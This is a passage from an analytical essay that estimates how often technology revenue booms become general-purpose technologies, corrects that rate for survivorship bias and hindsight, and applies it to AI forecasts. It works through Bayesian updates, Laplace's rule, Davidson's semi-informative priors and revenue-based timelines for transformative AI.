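- electricity (electric power, interurbans and nuclear power)
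- computing (computers, video games, the internet and smartphones)
- broadcasting (radio, television and 3D television)
- railways
- cars
- bicycles
- CB radio

Averaging the families' success rates gives 44%, almost the same as before. But when the interval is based on three successes in seven and corrected for missing failures, it widens from 2%–18% to 2%–25%.

The base rate should count each boom separately, because someone watching a particular boom wants to know about that boom. Counting a whole family as a success because one member succeeded would give four of the seven families, or 57%, which is the chance that a line of technology ever produces a general-purpose one.

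Grouping can also change the estimate itself. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used the Jeffreys prior to estimate the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction within ten years. No invention has done so, so the estimate depends only on the number of trials. It is 0.5% if each threatening invention counts as a trial and 4.5% if each distinct category of invention does.

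### Keeping hindsight out

Anyone who codes these cases today knows that the car succeeded and CB radio didn't. That knowledge can affect which products they call a boom, how they separate one product from the next, and how generously they read the evidence of wide use.

One remedy is to divide the work between two people, so that neither can adjust one judgement to suit the other. The first lists the booms from sales records, using figures only up to the year each product passed the threshold. After the time window has closed, the second receives the names of those products mixed with products that never boomed, and places each on the ladder of outcomes. The method is still imperfect because both people will already know how well-known technologies such as electricity turned out.

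A language model trained only on old text might come closer to a coder who doesn't know the outcome. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) published between 1700 and 1913. That text contains no record of what later became of the car, but researchers could use the model to estimate whether people in 1913 regarded motor cars and motor lorries as one product, or how many industries seemed likely to use them.

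A model's training cutoff has to be close to the boom. Training data up to 1913 covers the collapse of the bicycle craze, so a fair test of bicycles would need a cutoff of about 1896. For recent booms, *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, which would cover crypto and the second wave of virtual reality.

Later knowledge can also leak in, for example through notes that modern librarians added to scanned books. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes *Talkie*, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues report that it could name the American president in 1936. They tested their own model for leakage with 2,344 historical events and found that events after the cutoff were less predictable to it, as they should be.

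The 1913 model is also much weaker than modern ones. It scored 43% on an easy science test, against 77% for a smaller modern model. Almost 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library, which probably cover failed products less than trade magazines do, so the model could still have survivorship bias even if it has no hindsight.

Whoever does the coding, two coders should work separately and report how often they agree. Simple agreement is misleading when successes are rare. Suppose that each coder finds three general-purpose technologies among 25 booms, and that they have two of the three in common. They agree on 23 cases, or 92%. But two coders who each picked three booms at random would agree on 79% of cases on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

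kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement is (0.92 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The base rate is 8% if the two disputed booms are both failures and 16% if both are successes.

Researchers should also publish their rules before they look at outcomes. Golder and Tellis's *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997) has a good model for the rule that defines a boom. They noticed that a large percentage rise means little when sales are tiny, while a smaller rise can be a real takeoff when sales are large, so they drew one curve showing the growth required at each level of sales and applied it to every product category. This leaves researchers much less room to decide that a favourite example must have been a boom.

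### Rates from other samples

The corrected estimate can be set beside rates from samples with different sources and definitions.

| Sample | Share that succeeded | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Table of booms, corrected | 7% | General-purpose technology |
| 30 new markets (Bayus and colleagues) | 7% (2 of 30) | General-purpose technology |
| 16 technologies ranked by job adverts | 6% to 19% (1 to 3 of 16) | Likely or possible general-purpose technology |
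| Potentially transformative inventions (Freitas-Groff) | 17.8% | Transformed the world within 50 years |
| All historic inventions (Freitas-Groff) | 1.3% | Transformed the world within 50 years |

The match between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction in the first row relies on the same list of 30 markets. The 95% interval for two in 30 is also wide, from 1.4% to 20%. The list leaves out products that boomed and collapsed, which makes the rate too high, but it also includes products too small for the sales rule, which makes the rate too low.

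The third row comes from a study of job adverts by Goldfarb and colleagues, who judged machine learning a likely general-purpose technology and cloud computing and robotics possible ones. The technologies they studied had attracted attention on Gartner's charts, but many never had large sales. The one likely success, machine learning, is a form of AI, so using this rate to forecast AI would be circular.

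Freitas-Groff started from a published timeline of inventions and set a higher bar, requiring a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing. The 1.3% rate covers every invention on the timeline, most of which presumably never had a revenue boom. The 17.8% rate covers only distinct categories of invention for which Freitas-Groff could construct a story about how they would fundamentally alter the world. Such stories are easier to construct for inventions that did alter it, so hindsight probably inflates the 17.8%. Freitas-Groff calls the estimates rough and the definitions subjective.

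Two other figures don't belong in the table because neither measures how often revenue booms become general-purpose technologies. The Economist's estimate that a fifth of technologies complete the hype cycle describes a path through enthusiasm and disappointment. The 73% figure is the share of major innovations that had share-price bubbles, so it starts from the innovations rather than the booms.

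### Which group does AI belong to?

An event belongs to many groups, and its probability can change with the group it is placed in. Better data cannot remove this difficulty. Philosophers usually treat it as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a group of cases. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the other main interpretations also face versions of it, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore can't escape the problem by calling the base rate a personal judgement.

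The base rate for AI can vary a lot with the comparison group. Among all large revenue booms, the corrected rate is 7%. Among large computing booms, three of the four in the table succeeded, and the same correction for missing failures gives three in 13, or 23%. Earlier commercial AI booms might be the closest group, but the table has only one, expert systems, which failed. The Jeffreys estimate from that single case is 25%, which mostly reflects the prior.

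An even narrower group would be products that firms in most industries were already buying during the boom. The table may contain no failures of that kind. Multiplying the failures by ten would then have no effect, and the estimated rate would be 100% however many such failures people have forgotten.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions at once, because statistical methods can keep the errors small across all of them. A forecaster with hundreds of new booms to predict could try different groupings and see which predicted best. But AI is a single case, and the paper accepts that such methods cannot settle one.

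Critics of this kind of forecasting call it "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps citing the reference class that favours its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of rates still suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a very high or low estimate.

Corrected for survivorship, the base rate is 7% for all large revenue booms and 23% for computing booms. It is near 100% only for a group chosen so narrowly that it has no known failures. Someone who thinks AI is almost certain to become a general-purpose technology may be right, but needs evidence about AI itself, such as how many industries use it and what they have invented with it.

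## What the base rate implies for AI timelines

The most often cited evidence about AI is the revenue of its two largest specialist developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is usually reported as a run rate, which is revenue over a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. Their combined run rate reached $105 billion in August 2026. You and Bye put it at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024.

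The two companies' combined run rate is about $131 billion on newer figures. Anthropic told the American securities regulator that its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of both September and November, about 20% below its internal target.

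| Period | Combined run rate | Growth if continued for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.6-fold |
| January to March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11-fold |
| April to July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7-fold |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4-fold |

You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts for 2026 are too uncertain to take such calculations literally. Still, growth probably sped up until early 2026 and has slowed since.

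Anthropic's quarterly accounts, which are more reliable than run rates, also show a slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, but *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company warns that growth could slow sharply.

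OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says the run rate combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage. Adding the two companies' figures together also mixes their different ways of counting cloud sales.

AI still counts as a revenue boom. The sales rule requires American sales of about $16 billion a year, and the two companies would meet it even if only an eighth of their revenue came from the United States.

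### Updating the base rate

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to combine the base rate with this evidence. This requires a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing such growth if AI will become a general-purpose technology, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI won't.

At a base rate of 10%, a round number slightly above the 7% estimated earlier, the odds that a boom becomes a general-purpose technology are one to nine. If growth like AI's is ten times more common among booms that do than among those that don't, the odds for AI rise to ten to nine, or a probability of 53%. The table shows other combinations, including base rates of 2%, the low end of the interval around the earlier estimate, and 23%, the rate for computing booms.

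| Base rate | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| 7% | 18% | 43% | 69% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 77% |
| 23% | 47% | 75% | 90% |

The base rate already describes technologies that had revenue booms, so including the fact that AI had one in the ratio would count it twice. Only differences between AI's boom and the others can change the estimate.

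Past booms can't supply the ratio because they didn't grow as fast as AI has at such a large size. CB radio sales, for example, peaked at less than $1 billion a year. The internet may be the nearest precedent. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) reports that worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s and reached $800 billion in 2000. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has more than quadrupled every year on average since the start of 2024. The internet did become general-purpose, but one loosely similar case is not enough to estimate a ratio.

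Statistical corrections don't help either. A common way to handle empty categories is to add half a case to every category. Six of the 14 booms in the main count became general-purpose and eight didn't, and none of the 14 grew as AI has. After the correction, the rate of AI-like growth among the successes divided by the rate among the failures is (0.5 ÷ 7) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 9), or 1.3. If there were really 80 failures, and none of those had grown like AI either, the ratio would be 11.6. Both ratios depend only on the sizes of the groups, because neither group includes a boom that grew as AI has.

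So we have to estimate the ratio by reasoning about why revenue grows. A product with a narrow use should run out of new customers well before it earns $100 billion a year, which supports a high ratio. But a single use can be very lucrative, which supports a low one. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration of 2026 came from coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, which became much more useful around the end of 2025. They compare this with the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue went from $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, then grew more slowly. If most of the new money comes from software companies, it shows that AI is valuable to that industry but is much weaker evidence that AI is valuable to others. Ratios of 3 and 10 both seem reasonable.

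### Whether AI has already qualified

Some people would say this calculation is out of date because AI's uses and abilities in 2026 already make it a general-purpose technology. An engineer in 1925 didn't need a base rate to judge whether electric power was one, since factories everywhere were installing motors.

Raising a probability from 10% to 95% takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 170. That is far more than revenue growth could plausibly provide, but direct evidence on the three criteria can be much stronger.

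Continuing improvement is the easiest to establish. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In its 2026 update, the group puts the current score at 161, rising by about 15 points a year.

There is also some evidence that AI helps its users invent. The AI Futures Project cites two surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The surveys are not quite comparable, and staff of an AI company may well overestimate the speed-up. A study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Faster coding matters beyond the software industry because most industries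 now depend on software, but coding is only one kind of work.

Wide use is harder to confirm. Roughly 9% of American firms used AI in mid-2025, well short of the 25% that the test for virtual reality and crypto requires. Use has grown since, but the test requires two yearly surveys in a row, so AI can't pass it before 2027.

AI will probably become a general-purpose technology, though it is slightly early to call the matter settled. Only a strange sequence of events would stop AI from spreading now. The base rate was most useful in about 2023, when OpenAI's revenue had just reached $1 billion and there was little other evidence. It should now make only a small difference to estimates of whether AI will become general-purpose.

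### From general-purpose to transformative

Most forecasts about AI concern a much bigger change than the arrival of a general-purpose technology. Transformative AI would affect the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, which is the fourth rung of the ladder of outcomes, a lasting rise in the growth rate. A technology can become general-purpose and still fall far short of that. The internet became general-purpose, but economic growth in rich countries is not obviously faster than it was before.

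Revenue can be very large and still fall short of this. You and Bye estimate that if the two developers' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving at that point. A trillion dollars is less than 1% of the world economy.

People usually argue that AI could go further because it might automate research itself, which would make it an extreme case of the "microscope" kind of invention. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* focuses on systems that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky suggests these systems might make the world economy grow by 100% a year or more, compared with a few percent a year over the past two centuries.

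No boom in the illustrative table reached the fourth rung, so the base rate for transformative technologies is zero. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar point about predicting AI companies' revenue from the records of earlier start-ups that grew as fast. None of those start-ups' revenues ever grew to the size of the world economy, so the base rate would imply that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work, will never arrive. Lifland meant this as a criticism of the method. To predict when revenue growth will slow, a forecaster has to think about what the models will be able to do and can't rely on the historical frequency instead.

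### An event that has never happened

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that copes with a record of no successes by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It is equivalent to the uniform prior used earlier. After *n* cases with no successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

If none of the 24 recognised general-purpose technologies raised long-run growth on its own, the chance that a twenty-fifth would is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Someone who is 95% sure that AI will be general-purpose would then give it a 3.7% chance of being transformative, and someone who is 53% sure would give it 2%.

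The 1 in 26 estimate depends heavily on the prior. Laplace's rule starts at 50%, as if we expected half of all general-purpose technologies to transform growth. A forecaster who would start at one in *X* could instead use 1 ÷ (*X* + *n*), where *n* is the number of past cases.

| Probability before any cases | Probability after 24 failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 26 (3.8%) |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 34 (2.9%) |
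| 1 in 100 | 1 in 124 (0.8%) |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 324 (0.3%) |

Twenty-four cases are enough to correct a starting estimate of 50%, but they hardly change one of 1 in 300. The Jeffreys prior, which also starts at 50%, gives 2% after the same 24 cases.

The estimate also depends on how the cases are coded. Karnofsky points out that economic growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of history, so something must have raised it. If a historian credited plant domestication and animal domestication with changing long-run growth, there would be two successes in 24 cases, and Laplace's rule would give 3 in 26, or 11.5%.

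### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used the same mathematics to forecast AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He treated each year of AI research as a trial that might have produced AGI. The field began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

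Davidson rejected this answer because it assumes a 50% chance that researchers would have built AGI in their first year. If a trial is defined as a month, the implied chance of AGI in the first twelve months is an even stranger 12 in 13.

He therefore let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability. To find sensible values, he looked at groups such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A value of 1 in 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. His use of these groups is the same kind of comparison as the base rate for revenue booms, and it involves as much judgement.

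Davidson also defined trials by growth instead of by calendar year, using either the total researcher-years spent on AI or the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were increasing quickly, so the next few years would contain unusually many trials. The central estimate for 2036 rose to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. Averaging over the different versions, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 1% to 18% for 2036.

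If the simplest version is updated to count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4% to under 3%, because only ten trials remain. It falls even though AI improved more in those six years than in any earlier period of the same length. Davidson designed the method to ignore progress so that it would give a starting point people could adjust using other evidence, and in 2026 there is a great deal of that evidence.

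A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that giving it a probability makes no sense. Davidson had partly anticipated this, arguing that the trials don't have to be real because the same mathematics describes a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't help justify the figure of 1 in 300.

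### Why a rate gives no date

Davidson's model produces dates because it assigns a probability to each year, whereas the base rate for revenue booms is a single probability for a whole time window. AI's American sales probably passed 0.05% of GDP in late 2025 or early 2026, so a forty-year window would end in about 2065. A rate of 7% means a 7% chance of success by then, and the rate would be the same whether every past success had taken 5 years or 39.

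Of the six successes in the main count, four became general-purpose within 20 years and two took longer. If AI does become general-purpose, there is therefore perhaps a two-in-three chance that it will do so by about 2045. Six cases are too few for a more precise estimate, and nothing in the history supports spreading the probability evenly, which would give about 0.2% a year. The six cases also provide no information about when AI might become transformative, because none of them became transformative.

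### Turning revenue into dates

Forecasters who want a date usually pick a level of revenue that AI could reach only by transforming the economy, then estimate when it will get there. In the simplest version, from You and Bye, AI revenue will match the present world economy in about six years if it keeps tripling each year. They call this "very naively" extrapolated and don't offer it as a forecast.

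Erdil asked when AI could do all the work that people can do remotely. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so those jobs pay roughly $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

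Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to the whole industry. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion a quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. He preferred an intermediate projection, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles and revenue reaches $20 trillion in about 20 years.

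His main precedent for a slowdown is the internet. The revenue of internet companies doubled annually for ten years, but since 2000 it has doubled at most twice more, adjusted for inflation. He still gave a 30% chance to full automation of remote work within ten years.

The same approach works with the developers' own revenue. Starting from $131 billion, AI needs to grow about 150-fold to reach Erdil's threshold.

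| Assumption about growth | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| Triples every year | 4.6 |
| Keeps the pace of August to October 2026 (2.4-fold a year) | 5.7 |
| Starts by tripling, and each doubling takes 43% longer than the last | 18 |
| Rises by a fixed $120 billion a year, about the pace of 2026 | 166 |

The third row is close to Erdil's preferred curve, because a growth rate that falls by 30% makes the next doubling take 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times as long. All four rows start from the same revenue, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption about slowing growth.

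In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used a lower threshold, estimating when AI would account for a fifth of American GDP, or about $6 trillion. He guessed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as its developers earn, because customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. Developers would therefore need about $600 billion a year from American customers. They were then earning perhaps $10 billion a year from them, and revenue had been tripling annually. At that rate, revenue would take almost four more years to grow 60-fold, which points to 2029.

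Revenue has since exceeded that path. If half of the current $131 billion is American, American revenue still needs to grow about ninefold. That would take two years if it tripled annually, or two and a half at the latest growth rate, so the date is still late 2028 or the first half of 2029.

The multiplier of ten is the weakest part of this calculation. It implies that AI already adds about $650 billion a year to the American economy, or 2% of GDP. Some AI revenue replaces other spending, which would make the true multiplier smaller. With a multiplier of three, developers would need $2 trillion in annual revenue, which they would reach about a year later if revenue tripled every year. Greenblatt expected growth to slow, and gave roughly a 35% chance that revenue would keep growing exponentially and pass $600 billion before 2030. He also thought such extrapolations make very early dates plausible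 but don't rule out very late ones.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, relates revenue to the models' capabilities instead of the date. Its first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group fits an exponential curve to the leading developer's revenue and its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then estimates how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the milestone. This method allows for changes in the pace of progress. If companies built data centres more slowly, for example, both the scores and the predicted revenue would rise more slowly.

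So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or about tenfold a year. The forecasters expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold a year as their median for current growth. Even that may be too high, since Anthropic's run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of 2.4-fold a year, and its quarterly revenue grew at a pace of 4.7-fold a year.

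The revenue needed for the milestone is a guess, but changing it moves the date fairly little. A threshold ten times higher delays the date by 1.3 years if revenue grows sixfold annually, and by 2.6 years if it grows 2.4-fold.

The group gives revenue less weight than coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. One of its forecasters puts the speed-up at 2x now and at 20x for an Automated Coder. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. If it doubles every five months, that takes about 21 months. The forecasters prefer uplift because it is clearer what level would correspond to an Automated Coder, whereas revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

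Revenue, uplift and a third measure, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, all gave similar dates. The forecasters find this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent methods, because the same people chose the uncertain numbers in all three and already had views about the answer. They acknowledge the risk of unconscious bias and say that they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the numbers. Their dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. An Automated Coder would not be transformative AI, since it might speed up software development while most other work continued as before.

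### Objections and replies

Sceptics object that a trend is evidence about the future only if there is a reason for it to continue. A sandwich chain with sales of $4 billion, growing by 15% a year, would overtake today's American economy in about 64 years, and nobody treats this as a forecast. Anthropic's run rate grew about 300-fold in the three years to spring 2026, to $30 billion. Six more years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world economy.

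Investors don't seem to expect Anthropic to earn several trillion dollars a year soon. Landymore reports that the company listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and according to Forlini they were trading 45% higher in early December. The resulting value of about $2.2 trillion is high for a company with an $81 billion run rate, but it would be much higher if investors expected earnings on that scale.

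The best reply is that improving models can drive AI revenue, and sandwich revenue has no similar cause. You and Bye separate progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, meaning more customers for the existing ones. Diffusion usually slows after a few years, but if every large improvement in the models opens up a new set of uses, revenue can keep climbing even though growth from each set levels off. This is a reasonable explanation of the surges that ChatGPT started in 2023 and coding agents started in 2026. Accepting it also means accepting most of the sceptics' point, because the forecast then depends on how many more such improvements are coming, and we can't learn that from revenue.

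Another common objection is that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts this but argues that forecasters tend to predict the bend far too early. Official projections of solar power, for instance, expected growth to level off year after year while installations kept rising. For a trend that nobody understands, the article recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version it uses, the chance that a trend of *T* years continues for at least another *t* years is

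*T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

The article dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which gives a 78% chance that it lasts at least two more years. The combined revenue run rate has at least roughly tripled each year since the start of 2024, about three years. The chance that this growth continues for another 4.6 years, enough to reach $20 trillion, is then 3 ÷ 7.6, or 39%. Counting from 2019 raises it to 60%. The rule doesn't specify which start date to use, and it assumes that the trend is still going, which the latest quarter puts in doubt.

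Long extrapolations have failed before. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams studied the growth of coal extraction and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. He later predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Fisher and Severini argue that the modern dispute over AI is mostly about how technology has developed through history, and that technical knowledge of AI can't settle it. They think people who consider a transformation inevitable, rather than merely likely, have a heavy burden of argument.

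Karnofsky, who takes the second view, asks how heavy the burden should be. He estimated more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Davidson's central estimates for the same years were 8% and 13%, so specific evidence about AI had to raise the 2036 estimate only slightly but the 2060 one by a lot. The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's work. Karnofsky also grants that two centuries of steady growth are a good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

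The next year of revenue will help separate the fast forecasts from the slow ones. Another tripling from August 2026 would bring the combined run rate to about $315 billion in August 2027. If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to grow from $81 billion to $265 billion in about nine months to reach that total.
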